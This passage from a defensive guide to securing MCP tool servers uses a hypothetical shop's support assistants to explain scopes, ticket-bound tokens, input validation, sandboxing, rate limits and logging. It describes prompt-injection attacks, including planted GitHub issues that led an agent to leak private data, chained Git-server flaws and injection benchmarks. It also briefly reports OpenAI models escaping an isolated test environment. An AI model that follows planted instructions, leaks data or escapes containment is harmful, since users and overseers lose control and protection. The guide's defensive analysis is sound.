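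The server also determines which scopes each challenge includes. Model Context Protocol describes a minimum approach, which includes only the scopes for the current operation, but recommends adding related scopes that people commonly use together. An extended approach adds whatever the client may need soon. This is close to another mistake on the same list, bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. For the shop, the minimum approach means about three extra approvals per employee on the first tokens of the day, which seems a small burden.

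Step-up authorization doesn't prove that a person is present. WorkOS distinguishes what a token may do from how recently and how strongly a human signed in. MCP's step-up flow covers only what the token may do, and the specification doesn't include the OAuth extension that covers sign-in. If the authorization server remembers that the employee once approved refunds, it may issue the wider token without asking them again. A hijacked assistant could then gain `refunds:write` just by trying to issue a refund.

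Client support may also vary, so the shop should test the exchange with every client it approves. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out a discrepancy between MCP's 403 exchange and the documentation for OpenAI's Apps SDK.

### Clients that request every scope

If the developer forgets to put `scope="orders:read"` in the first reply, the client requests every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata document. If the developer has listed all five scopes there, the assistant requests all five before it has done any work.

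The Model Context Protocol prescribes this fallback because a general-purpose client can't know what `attachments:fetch` means at a particular organization, so the authorization server and the user should choose which permissions to grant. Yet the protocol's security guidance describes an attack that begins with this fallback: a server advertises every scope, a client requests them all, and an attacker steals the resulting token. The same guidance warns that people abandon consent pages that list too many permissions. Those who don't will probably click "approve" so they can get on with their work.

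The two pieces of advice are compatible only if `scopes_supported` is a short list. According to the specification, the field is meant to contain the minimum scopes needed for basic functionality, but its name suggests a complete list, and a careful developer could easily fill it in that way.

A server's owner can prevent the problem without changing any client:

- Put a `scope` value in every 401 reply, so that the client never needs the fallback.
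- List only `orders:read` in `scopes_supported`. The specification doesn't require servers to advertise every scope they use.
- Set the authorization server's default to `orders:read` as well, because a client that finds no list at all leaves the scope out of its request.
- Accept tokens that carry fewer scopes than the client requested, so that a cautious user can decline some of them.

Connecting a new client and decoding its first token will show whether these settings work. They affect only clients that follow them, because a compromised client can request any scope whose name it knows. The authorization server therefore still needs its own rules about which employees may hold which scopes.

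### Limits on order, amount and time

`refunds:write` doesn't specify which order, how much money or for how long, and a hostile caller can exploit all three gaps.

The server should allow a refund only for an order that belongs to the customer on the employee's open ticket. The shop can't express this with ordinary scopes, because it would need a separate scope for each order.

The server should check that the refund amount does not exceed what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds on that order. Otherwise a caller could refund £18.50 for the mug five times. The shop might also require further approval once refunds on an order exceed £100 in total. If the threshold applied to each refund separately, a caller who knew it could split £300 into four refunds of £75. MCP lets a server choose the required scope from a request's arguments, so the server could require an additional scope,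 `refunds:large`, above £100.

A token's expiry limits only how long the credential works, so permissions need their own time limits. For example, the permission to refund an order should end when the ticket closes, even if the token has 40 minutes left.

If each ticket covers one order, a hijacked assistant under these limits could refund at most £4,000 without further approval in a shift of 40 tickets. If the scope were its only restriction, it could keep refunding any order in the database until someone noticed.

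### The exposure of one token

In the worst design, the employee's token carries all five scopes and `export_report` accepts a request for every customer, so one call can export 200,000 customer records.

In a better design, each token works for only one ticket. When an employee opens a ticket, the helpdesk system notifies the authorization server, which issues a token containing the ticket's number. The support server checks that the ticket is still open and returns only the record of the customer on that ticket. An employee handles 40 tickets in a shift, so someone who controlled the assistant all day could read at most 40 records instead of 200,000. Someone who stole a single token could read one.

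| What one caller holds | Records exposed in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|
| All scopes, with unrestricted export | 200,000, in one call |
| `customers:read` only, at one call a second | 28,800 |
| Ticket-bound tokens, but the agent can open tickets | 14,400 |
| Ticket-bound tokens, and only employees open tickets | 40 |

The third row shows why the agent must not be able to open tickets itself. If it could, it would open one for each customer whose record it targeted. At one call a second and two calls per record, it would copy the whole database in 14 shifts.

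The figure of 40 depends on several other assumptions:

- Each ticket concerns one customer, and the agent can't change which customer that is.
- The other tools obey the same limit. A single search that returned every customer's address would undo it.
- The attacker controls one employee's assistant. A poisoned help page that hijacked all 60 would expose 2,400 records a shift.
- The helpdesk checks who is writing. If its web form lets anyone open a ticket in another customer's name, an attacker can choose whose records the assistant is allowed to read.

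Ticket-bound tokens require a custom connection between the helpdesk and the authorization server. A simpler version keeps ordinary tokens and has the support server look up which ticket `staff-17` currently has open. It gives the same limit of 40, but until a stolen token expires, it works for each new ticket the employee opens.

Either version will block some honest work. An employee who suspects that one person has two accounts needs to see both records, and a manager needs the monthly report. The shop can handle these cases through a supervisor's account, which is better than loosening the limit for all 60 employees.

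### The GitHub demonstration

The GitHub leak in the NSA's guidance comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which demonstrates it on repositories the researchers had set up for the purpose. A user had one public repository, where anyone could post an issue (a bug report or comment), and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue with planted instructions. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues.

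The agent read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The NSA attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works with fully trusted tools. The server's code had no flaw either. The malicious calls were well formed, and the user's credentials allowed all of them.

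GitHub's scopes made such credentials easy to create. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope gives full read and write access to public and private repositories. The narrower `public_repo` scope covers only public ones and would have kept the agent from accessing the private data. But a user who also wanted help with private code would need `repo`, which can't be restricted to one repository. GitHub recommends its newer GitHub Apps, which have finer permissions. In its *Official Technical Assessment* of the server, the UK environment department, Defra, warns of "scope creep" when users grant access out of habit.

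Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstration, since the agent had to read from one repository and write to another, but it would also stop legitimate tasks that need two repositories. Since MCP no longer has sessions, whoever enforces the rule has to decide which calls belong together. Invariant Labs sells a product that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them.

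GitHub has since introduced Lockdown mode (GitHub, 2025), which withholds text written by people who lack permission to change a public repository's code. With this mode on, the server would return an error for an attempt to open the planted issue, but also for an attempt to open a stranger's genuine bug report, which may be why the mode is optional. The server also now removes invisible text from issues by default, but it doesn't remove visible instructions.

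These changes reduce the chance of a hijacking, whereas narrower permissions reduce the damage from one. GitHub (2026) took a step toward narrower permissions by adding on-demand scope challenges for OAuth users. For users with older personal tokens, the server hides tools that their tokens' scopes don't cover.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a flaw in Lockdown mode itself. When several people shared one server over HTTP, the server ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the first user's credentials, another case of caller identity confusion.

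### Experiments with policies for each task

Scopes stay fixed even though the access an agent needs changes from task to task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes a separate policy for each task. A policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that matches none.

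In the shop example, the request to refund the mug might produce one rule allowing `search_orders` for order A-1042 and another allowing `issue_refund` for that order up to £18.50. If the ticket's planted text then led the agent to look up another customer, the call to `read_customer` would fail because no rule allows it.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. Some tasks can't be planned fully in advance, so the model may propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. An attacker may have written that result, which makes the proposal suspect. Progent therefore compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

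*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The new policy may allow a call that the old one blocked only with approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. A hijacked model can therefore propose more access for itself but can't grant it.

The researchers ran Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. The agent used GPT-4o.

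| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, first policy only, no updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, all expansions approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, all expansions approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that Progent caused at most a marginal reduction in the number of legitimate tasks agents completed. Newer models were less vulnerable to begin with, so Progent had fewer attacks to stop. Only 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent, and 0.5 percent succeeded with it.

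The headline result of 1.0 percent mainly shows that the model wrote good policies. It doesn't test the solver's guarantee, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead the model to relax its own policy. That criticism seems to concern a version of Progent without the solver check, but it still applies to anyone who approves all expansions automatically.

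One comparison supports limiting arguments as well as tools. A simpler defence removed the tools a task didn't need but, like a scope, didn't restrict how the agent used the rest. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the planning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that sees only the user's request and writes the plan, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every call.

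If the employee asked such an assistant to refund the order in a ticket, the privileged model would write a short program that reads the ticket, extracts the order number and issues the refund. Planted text could corrupt the order number but couldn't add a call to `read_customer`. The interpreter would also record that the number came from a customer's ticket, so a policy could require a check that the order belongs to that customer.

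CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies CaMeL in multi-agent systems, calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. The loss is likely to be greatest for tasks in which the untrusted text determines what to do next, such as "deal with whatever this customer wants", which are common in support work. Before adopting either system, the shop could replay a month of old tickets and count how many it can no longer complete.

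Neither system would stop the refund for a mug that arrived intact, because the employee asked for a refund and so the policy allows one. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs and attacks that only alter what the agent writes.

### Where the policy has to run

These experiments assume an honest user and software that the attacker can't modify. Their results therefore apply to a hijacked agent, and probably to an agent that exceeds its instructions, but not to a compromised client, a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen token.

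A policy inside the assistant, like any other check in the host, doesn't restrict any of those three. Progent can also run as a proxy between the agent and its tools, but this helps only if the server refuses calls that arrive by another route. If the support server still accepts direct requests from employees' computers, a thief can bypass the proxy.

The shop should therefore enforce its essential limits in the support server or in a gateway that every call must pass through. The server can't base a policy on the employee's request, because MCP keeps the conversation in the host, but it can look up the open ticket, which is a fair substitute for the task. Limiting access to the ticket's records in effect gives each task its own small policy, which applies whatever software the caller runs.

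Policies in the assistant are still worth having because they can be more specific. The server's policies can use only the fact that the employee is handling a ticket about order A-1042, while the assistant's can also use the employee's request, which was about the delivery date and didn't mention a refund.

### When to ask a person

Careful human review stopped every AgentDojo attack in the Progent experiment, and Invariant Labs' demonstration depended on the user not reviewing calls carefully. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers think checking each action would prevent the attack, but suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead.

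If an employee handles 40 tickets in an eight-hour shift and each takes five tool calls, confirming every call would mean answering 200 prompts, or one every 2.4 minutes. Nearly all would be harmless, so the employee would learn to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. The shop's record of approvals would then be very weak evidence that the employee had checked the calls.

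Progent's results suggest that a system can ask for approval much less often. Only 6 percent of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. If every call in the shop led to an update and the same share needed approval, the employee would see 12 prompts a shift. The perfect score is probably a best case, though, because the reviewer's task was to examine policies, not to clear a queue of tickets. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong expansion weakens the protection.

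Approvals can also become out of date. The NSA warns that an approved server can often change its capabilities or data access without asking users to approve it again. If the shop later let `export_report` send files by email, approval of the old version should no longer count.

Human approval suits large refunds better than reads of customer records. Reads happen on almost every ticket, and the ticket-bound limit can control them automatically. Large refunds are rare, and a person can judge one from a single line that names the customer, the item and the amount. The support server should write that line from its own database, since a hijacked model could describe the refund misleadingly. It should also tie the approval to that order and amount so that nobody can reuse it. WorkOS points to an MCP feature that could deliver the approval request. The server sends the user to a web page and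 must verify who opens the link, so the client doesn't control the decision.

The shop still has to choose the refund amount above which it asks a colleague to check. Suppose it makes 600 refunds a day, of which 30 exceed £100 and 300 exceed £20, and each check takes two minutes. A threshold of £100 takes an hour of staff time a day and lets a hijacked assistant refund £4,000 in a shift. A threshold of £20 reduces that to £800 but takes ten hours a day, and each employee would check five refunds a day instead of one every two days. Unless hijackings are frequent, £100 seems the better choice.

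## Validating arguments and containing execution

Limits on a token work only if the server's code does what its developer intended, and malformed calls can make it do something else. If `export_report` can overwrite the program that enforces the refund limit, an attacker can use it to remove the limit. The shop needs to check every argument before using it, and to restrict what the server can do in case a check is missing or wrong.

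### Five layers of validation

The Model Context Protocol requires servers to "validate all tool inputs" but leaves the method to developers. A sound method has five steps. The server checks the argument's size and type against the tool's input schema, then converts it to a standard form so that different spellings of the same value become identical. It checks the result against the permitted values, and then against the caller's rights and current task. Finally, it passes the value to the database, shell or file system in a way that prevents any part of it from acting as a command.

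| Layer | File name in `export_report` | URL in `fetch_attachment` | Amount in `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and type | Text of up to 64 characters | Text of up to 2,000 characters | A number from 0.01 to 1,000 |
| Standard form | A full path, with links followed | Separate protocol, host and path | Whole pence |
| Permitted values | Inside the reports folder | HTTPS, on the shop's upload host | No more than the customer paid, minus earlier refunds |
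| Rights and task | A manager's token, and no colleague's file of that name | A file attached to the open ticket | An order on the open ticket |
| Safe passing | Create a new file or fail | Refuse redirects, limit size and time | Record the refund before paying it |

The order matters because a check on unconverted text can miss other spellings. For example, a developer might reject file names that contain the symbols for "go up one folder", but an encoded version of those symbols would pass if the code decoded the name after the check.

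### What a schema lets through

A careful schema for `issue_refund` might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4,8}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 1000 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema rejects negative amounts and arguments that the developer never defined. It would still accept a £900 refund on an £18.50 mug, because a schema can't look up what the customer paid. The server's own code has to check the refund against that amount.

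Even the right comparison can fail if two identical requests arrive together. The server could check both before recording a refund for the mug, and then pay twice. To prevent this, the server should lock the order, check the remaining balance and record the refund before it contacts the payment system. When it checks the second request, there will be nothing left to refund.

Many schemas are looser than this one. An example weather tool in the Model Context Protocol's documentation takes a location as plain text, described as "City name or zip code". The description guides the model, but a validator doesn't enforce it. Another example tool accepts any database query as text. No practical schema could separate safe queries from destructive ones, so the database account the tool uses has to restrict which queries can run.

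For `export_report`, a pattern that allows only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens before `.csv` would reject the dangerous file names. But `january.csv` could be a link to a file somewhere else on the disk. The following Python code converts the name to a full path, follows any links and checks where the path ends up:

```python
REPORTS = Path("/srv/reports").resolve()

def report_path(filename):
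    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise ValueError("The file must be in the reports folder")
    return path
```

The last comparison uses whole folder names because a simpler test of whether the path starts with `/srv/reports` would also accept `/srv/reports-old`. The server would be safer still if it chose the file name itself and kept the employee's title for the report as a label in the database.

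JSON Schema's `format` keyword can check that the URL passed to `fetch_attachment` is well formed, but many validators ignore the keyword unless the developer enables it, and it would accept an internal page's URL anyway. If the tool had to fetch files from any website, the server would need to look up each host's IP address, reject internal ones, and connect to the address it had checked, since a second lookup could return a different one. It would have to repeat this for every redirect. The shop can avoid the problem by accepting an attachment number instead of a URL.

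The search text in `search_orders` shows why passing arguments safely needs its own layer. If the code pastes the text into a database query, a search for a customer called O'Brien may fail because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the text. A hostile caller can use the same flaw to change the query. Banning apostrophes would block legitimate searches for names like O'Brien. With a parameterised query, the server sends the query and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

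When a value fails validation, the server's error message should state the rule, such as which characters a file name may contain. It should leave out the server's folder names and database errors, which would help a hostile caller more than an honest one.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic maintains `mcp-server-git`, an official tool server for Git and a model for other developers. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the AI security company Cyata, describes three flaws that the company's researchers found in 2025, all of which a hijacked agent could exploit.

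CVE-2025-68145 was a missing check on permitted values. The server's `--repository` option was supposed to confine it to one repository, but the server didn't check the folder named in each tool call's `repo_path` argument against that option. A caller could therefore work on any repository that the server's account could reach.

CVE-2025-68143 was a similar omission in `git_init`, the tool for creating repositories. The other tools needed an existing repository, but a caller could use `git_init` to create one in almost any folder and then use the other tools to read the files there.

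In CVE-2025-68144, the server passed an argument to Git unsafely. The `git_diff` tool compares versions of code and expects the name of a version. The server put the caller's value directly onto Git's command line, where Git reads a value that starts with a hyphen as an option. Some options make Git write to a file, so a caller could overwrite files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that `git_checkout` had the same flaw.

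On its own, the Git server let a caller read and destroy files. The contents of the files it read went into the model's context, and Cyata notes that the server offered no direct way to send them to an attacker. An attacker could do more harm when the same agent could also write files, either through Anthropic's file system server or through a code editor's built-in tools. Git can run commands specified in a repository's settings, so a hijacked agent could create a repository with the Git server, change its settings with the file-writing tool and run an attacker's code. This was possible even though neither server offered a tool for running arbitrary commands.

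Cyata says the flaws work "on any configuration out of the box". That fits reading and overwriting files, but running code required the second tool. Cyata says some of the file-writing routes have since become more restricted.

### What the fixes changed

Cyata first reported the problems on 24 June 2025, and the report was closed as informative the next day. Anthropic reopened it a month later, after Cyata sent evidence of file overwriting and code execution, and accepted it in September. The public identifiers and the last of the three fixes followed on 17 December, 176 days after the first report.

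One of the fixes came before December. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) records that Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories. This was a good fix because it removed the need to validate the tool's arguments.

The December release dealt with the other two flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) explains that the server now resolves the configured and requested folders, following any links, and checks that the requested folder lies inside the configured one. Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145* adds that this check runs at the single point where every tool call enters the server, so developers can't forget it when they add a tool. The check needs a configured folder to compare against, so it shouldn't be expected to confine a server started without the `--repository` option. For `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, the server now rejects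 values that start with a hyphen and uses Git to confirm that the rest refer to a real version.

The check added in the December release covered the repository passed to `git_add`, but not the list of files the tool also takes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2630* (2026) reports that a caller could add files from outside the repository until version 2026.1.14. Because one tool can take several paths, anyone reviewing a tool server should list every argument that ends up as a path, not just every tool.

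INCIBE lists 2025.12.17 as the version that introduced the December fixes, while GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists 2025.12.18. Users can ignore the difference and install 2026.1.14 or later.

Severity ratings for these flaws also vary. The Hacker News (2026) gives the `git_init` flaw 8.8 out of 10 (high) under version 3 of the standard scoring system, while INCIBE rates it medium under version 4. A team that patches only high-severity flaws might have skipped this one if it saw only the INCIBE rating.

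VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes the same hyphen mistake in three tools of an unrelated Git server. The shop should check for it wherever its code starts another program, because many command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option.

### New risks from richer schemas

Until July 2026, the top level of a tool's input schema could contain only a type, a list of properties and a list of required ones. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed allowing the full vocabulary of the JSON Schema standard, and the July revision adopted the proposal. A developer can now write a schema that requires either an order number or an email address. The change allows stricter validation but creates two new risks.

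A schema can use `$ref` to refer to rules stored elsewhere, including at a web address. A validator that downloaded them automatically would let the schema's author send requests from inside someone else's network, perhaps for an internal page or a file large enough to exhaust the machine's memory. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids implementations from fetching such references automatically. Developers may add a mode that does, but it must be off by default and should fetch only from approved hosts or at least reject internal addresses.

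The specification recommends rejecting a schema if the validator can't load an external rule. Suppose the shop kept its refund limit in a shared file. If the file failed to load and the validator skipped it, the validator would accept any amount, and the developer might not notice because legitimate refunds would still work.

The other risk is that some schemas take a long time to check. With a keyword such as `oneOf`, the validator has to try every listed alternative to confirm that exactly one fits. If a schema offers three alternatives and each contains the whole schema again, each level of nesting in the argument triples the work. An argument nested ten levels deep could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 checks, and one nested 15 levels deep more than 14 million.

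The specification recommends limits on a schema's depth, its number of parts or the time each validation may take. In this example, only the time limit would reliably help, because the schema is small and the caller decides how deeply to nest the argument. The shop could also reject deeply nested arguments before validation starts, since none of its tools needs them.

McBride and Hungerford describe both risks as coming from malicious tool definitions, so the risks mainly threaten hosts and clients that read other people's schemas. The shop's developers write their own schemas, which callers can't change. A gateway that collects tools from many servers is more exposed, as is a service that lets its customers define tools.

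The new keywords give the server another reason to do its own checking. McBride and Hungerford warn that older clients may fail to validate schemas that use them.

### How common injection and path flaws are

Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist* makes the widely repeated claim that 82 percent of MCP servers are open to path traversal, in which a file name leads outside its intended folder. It cites a survey of 2,614 implementations in early 2026. It adds that more than a third are susceptible to command injection, in which part of an argument runs as a command.

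The figures come from an earlier study by the security company Endor Labs and measure the use of sensitive APIs instead. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) analysed 10,663 code repositories and found that 82 percent of servers "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls". *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) gives the breakdown for 2,614 implementations, presumably a subset: 82 percent use file operations "prone to" path traversal, 67 percent use functions related to code injection, and 34 percent use functions related to command injection.

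These patterns are risky, but they become vulnerabilities only if a hostile argument can reach them without an adequate check. The shop's `export_report` would probably count towards the 82 percent both before and after the developer added the path check, because both versions write files. The figures therefore indicate how many developers need adequate checks, but not how many failed to add them.

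For *Hunt Them All*, the security company TrendAI had an AI agent search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for flaws. The agent reported 17,558, and just over 15,000 remained after a second pass removed obvious errors. The researchers sampled 2,287 of these, and a stricter agent kept 438. People checked those by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1 percent of the sample.

More than half of the 438 failed because the agent ignored the context. For example, it reported that a caller could change a database through a flawed query when the server already let callers change that database. Such a flaw may still deserve a fix, but it does not increase the caller's exposure.

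TrendAI's estimate for the whole population is weaker. TrendAI multiplies 4.1 percent by 19,000 repositories to get about 770 vulnerable repositories, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But 4.1 percent is the share of reported flaws that were real, and a repository can have several reported flaws or none. Applying that rate to the remaining reports, of which there are about 15,000, gives roughly 610 real flaws in an unknown number of repositories. Both figures leave out any real flaws that the stricter agent discarded.

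In a separate analysis, TrendAI found 4,982 security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers (23 percent). The gap between this and the company's 4 percent figure suggests that the result depends heavily on what counts as an issue. More usefully, TrendAI found that popularity and verification badges didn't reliably indicate a safer server.

Tests on running servers give stronger evidence than source code alone. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 MCP servers on the public internet and fully tested 414. Of the vulnerabilities it found, 68 received entries in GitHub's register of security advisories. Dividing 68 by 414 would not give the share of vulnerable servers, since one server can have several flaws.

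Collections of published flaws can't provide a rate either, but they show which mistakes recur. They have to be compiled carefully because MCP also stands for other things. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 public records and kept 24. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) kept 35 of 116, then added flaws from project pages for a total of 53 flaws in 45 servers.

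Most of the 24 entries in the collection involve command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on the machine. TrendAI confirmed a similar mix of flaws, but database injection was the most common at 26 percent, followed by remote code execution at 22.5 percent and path traversal at 19 percent. TrendAI often traced the remote code execution to servers that wrap a well-known command-line program, as the Git server does. If time is limited, the shop should start with its database queries, file paths and any code that launches another program.

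### Containing a server when validation fails

If Anthropic's own example server lacked basic checks, the shop should expect to miss some too. Containment limits what the server's code can reach, whatever arguments it accepts.

A separate account on the machine gives the server access to only the files it needs. Database accounts can be restricted in the same way. If `search_orders` uses an account that can only read orders, a caller who alters its query still can't read customer records or delete anything.

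Restricting file access goes further by hiding the rest of the disk. For instance, a container can give the support server read-only access to its own program and let it write only to the reports folder. A flaw in `export_report` could then damage other reports but not the code that checks refunds.

A process sandbox restricts what a program can do through the operating system, such as starting other programs. The support server doesn't need to start any, so the shop can forbid it. That rule would block many command injection attacks, though an attacker might still misuse the server's own code.

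An outbound network filter limits which machines the server can contact. The support server needs to reach only its database, the payment system and the upload host. With everything else blocked, `fetch_attachment` couldn't open the internal administration page or send a customer's phone number to an attacker's website. The filter should run outside the server's machine or container so that someone who takes over the server can't switch it off.

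The table applies these measures to the Git server. Its entries are deduced from how each measure works, because Cyata reports no tests of the measures.

| Measure | Reading files elsewhere | Overwriting files | Running code with a file server's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account with rights to one repository | Stopped | Limited to that repository | Code runs with only that account's rights |
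| Only the repository's folder visible | Stopped | Limited to that repository | Code runs but sees only that folder |
| Process sandbox that allows only Git | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Outbound network filter | Not stopped | Not stopped | Code runs but can't send data out |

A separate account or a restricted view of the disk would have prevented most of the harm, and either is simpler to set up than a process sandbox. The sandbox would also interfere with legitimate work, because developers have Git run commands for their own automatic checks.

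The network filter around the Git server offers limited protection because it doesn't cover traffic from other tools. When the Git server returns a stolen file as a tool result, the file goes to the host, and the agent can then send it out through another tool.

For the same reason, containment has to cover all the servers that work together. If the file system server still runs with the user's full rights, a hijacked agent can use it to read or change files that the Git server can't access. Kennedy recommends recording which servers run side by side and assessing them as one system.

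Sandboxes can also fail. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped an isolated test environment. This is a reason to also run sandboxed code under a restricted account, so that it has few rights if it escapes.

### A valid refund to the wrong person

When a hijacked assistant requests a refund for a mug that arrived intact, the request passes all five layers of validation as well as the token checks. The order number matches the pattern, and the amount converts to 1,850 pence, exactly what the customer paid. The server locks the order, finds no earlier refund, records the new one and passes the amount to the payment system correctly.

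Containment doesn't help, because the server behaves normally. It uses its own account, touches no unusual files, starts no other program and contacts only the payment system. Blocking that connection would also stop refunds to customers whose mugs really had broken.

All of these checks compare the request with the shop's records, but the shop has no record of whether the mug broke. It could require customers to return broken items and have the warehouse scan each parcel. The server could then refuse a refund until the parcel has been scanned. For an £18.50 mug, the postage and delay would probably cost the shop more than an occasional false claim, but the scan would be worth requiring for a £400 coffee machine.

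## Limiting rates, logging calls and testing the defences

A single false refund of £18.50 costs the shop little. But the checks so far examine each call separately, so a caller who gets one harmful call past them can usually repeat it. Rate limits cap the number of repeats, and logs help the shop notice them.

### Limits per user, tool and value

If a thief has a broad token and can keep renewing the access, and the shop hasn't tied lookups to tickets, the server's rate limit determines how long it takes to copy all 200,000 customer records. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, sets a default of 100 calls in any five minutes. The table compares that default with three other rates, assuming the thief makes calls around the clock and gets one record from each.

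| Lookups allowed | Time to copy 200,000 records |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 5.6 hours |
| 100 every five minutes (Microsoft's default) | 6.9 days |
| 60 an hour | 139 days |
| 5 an hour, an employee's normal pace | 4.6 years |

A limit of 60 lookups an hour is 12 times the normal pace, so it would rarely interrupt honest work. It still allows 480 lookups in a shift, so the shop should add a daily limit, such as 80 records per employee.

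No rate limit that lets employees do their jobs will stop a patient thief. At 5 lookups an hour, a thief using an employee's account takes 40 records in a shift. On a day when the employee also looks up 40, the total only just reaches the daily limit. On the employee's day off, the thief's lookups look like an ordinary shift.

Errico and colleagues recommend limits for each user and each tool. The server should count calls across all of a user's tokens, so that a thief can't reset the count by renewing a stolen token. Microsoft's draft counts calls per agent instead. If the shop gave all 60 assistants one agent ID, together they would normally make about 125 calls every five minutes (25 an hour each), and the default limit would block some of those calls. With separate IDs, each assistant could make 1,200 calls an hour, or 48 times what it needs.

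For `read_customer`, the server should count records rather than calls, in case a later version returns several per call. For `issue_refund`, it should count the total amount refunded. If an employee normally refunds about £300 a day without a colleague's approval, a daily limit of £600 would reduce what a hijacked assistant could take in a shift from £4,000 to £600.

The draft uses a sliding window. For each new call, the gateway counts the calls in the previous five minutes and refuses the new one if there are already 100. This prevents a caller from using one allowance just before the hour and another just after it. All 100 calls can still arrive within seconds, so a tool that is slow to run also needs a limit per second. If several copies of a server share the work, they must also share the count, or a caller could use the full allowance at each copy.

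The NSA warns that callers can also exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, and that this overload is hard to distinguish from a busy period. The support server should therefore limit how long each search can run.

A limit per user doesn't contain an attack that hijacks every user's assistant at once. If a poisoned help page hijacked all 60 assistants, they could read 3,600 records an hour without any of them exceeding its hourly limit of 60. The shop normally reads 300 records an hour in total, so it could set an alarm at 600. If it automatically blocked reads at that point instead, an attacker could trigger the block to lock out the whole support team.

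### A useful log entry

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. For the refund on the mug, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T11:20:04Z",
  "trace_id": "7f3a91c2",
  "user": "staff-17",
  "client": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
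  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50 },
  "ticket": "T-5531",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "reason": "within order balance and daily limit",
  "result_hash": "41d07be9"
}
```

The user and client come from the verified token. The gateway or server creates the trace identifier and passes it to the payment system, so that an investigator can match the records each system keeps of the same refund. (Real identifiers and hashes would be longer.)

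The exact parameters of a call can include passwords or customers' details, which would make the log worth stealing. The server should keep order numbers and amounts unchanged but remove credentials and personal text. A hash of the result lets an investigator check whether a saved copy of a reply is the one the server sent, without storing a customer's address in the log. The hash should be keyed with a secret, because otherwise someone who stole the log could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

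The server should also log refused calls, since they may be the only sign of someone looking for a way in. For a refund, it should write the log entry before it contacts the payment system and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the shop will still know that a payment may have gone out.

The audit record in Microsoft's draft contains the time, agent, tool, parameters, decision, reason and approval status. It has no fields for the user, the result hash or a trace identifier, so the shop would need to add them. The draft also describes a tool server that keeps only its latest 1,000 calls by default. At 10 calls a second, an attacker could push out all evidence of an earlier theft in 100 seconds. The shop should send its log entries to a separate system where the support server can add entries but not change or delete them.

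### Detecting misuse

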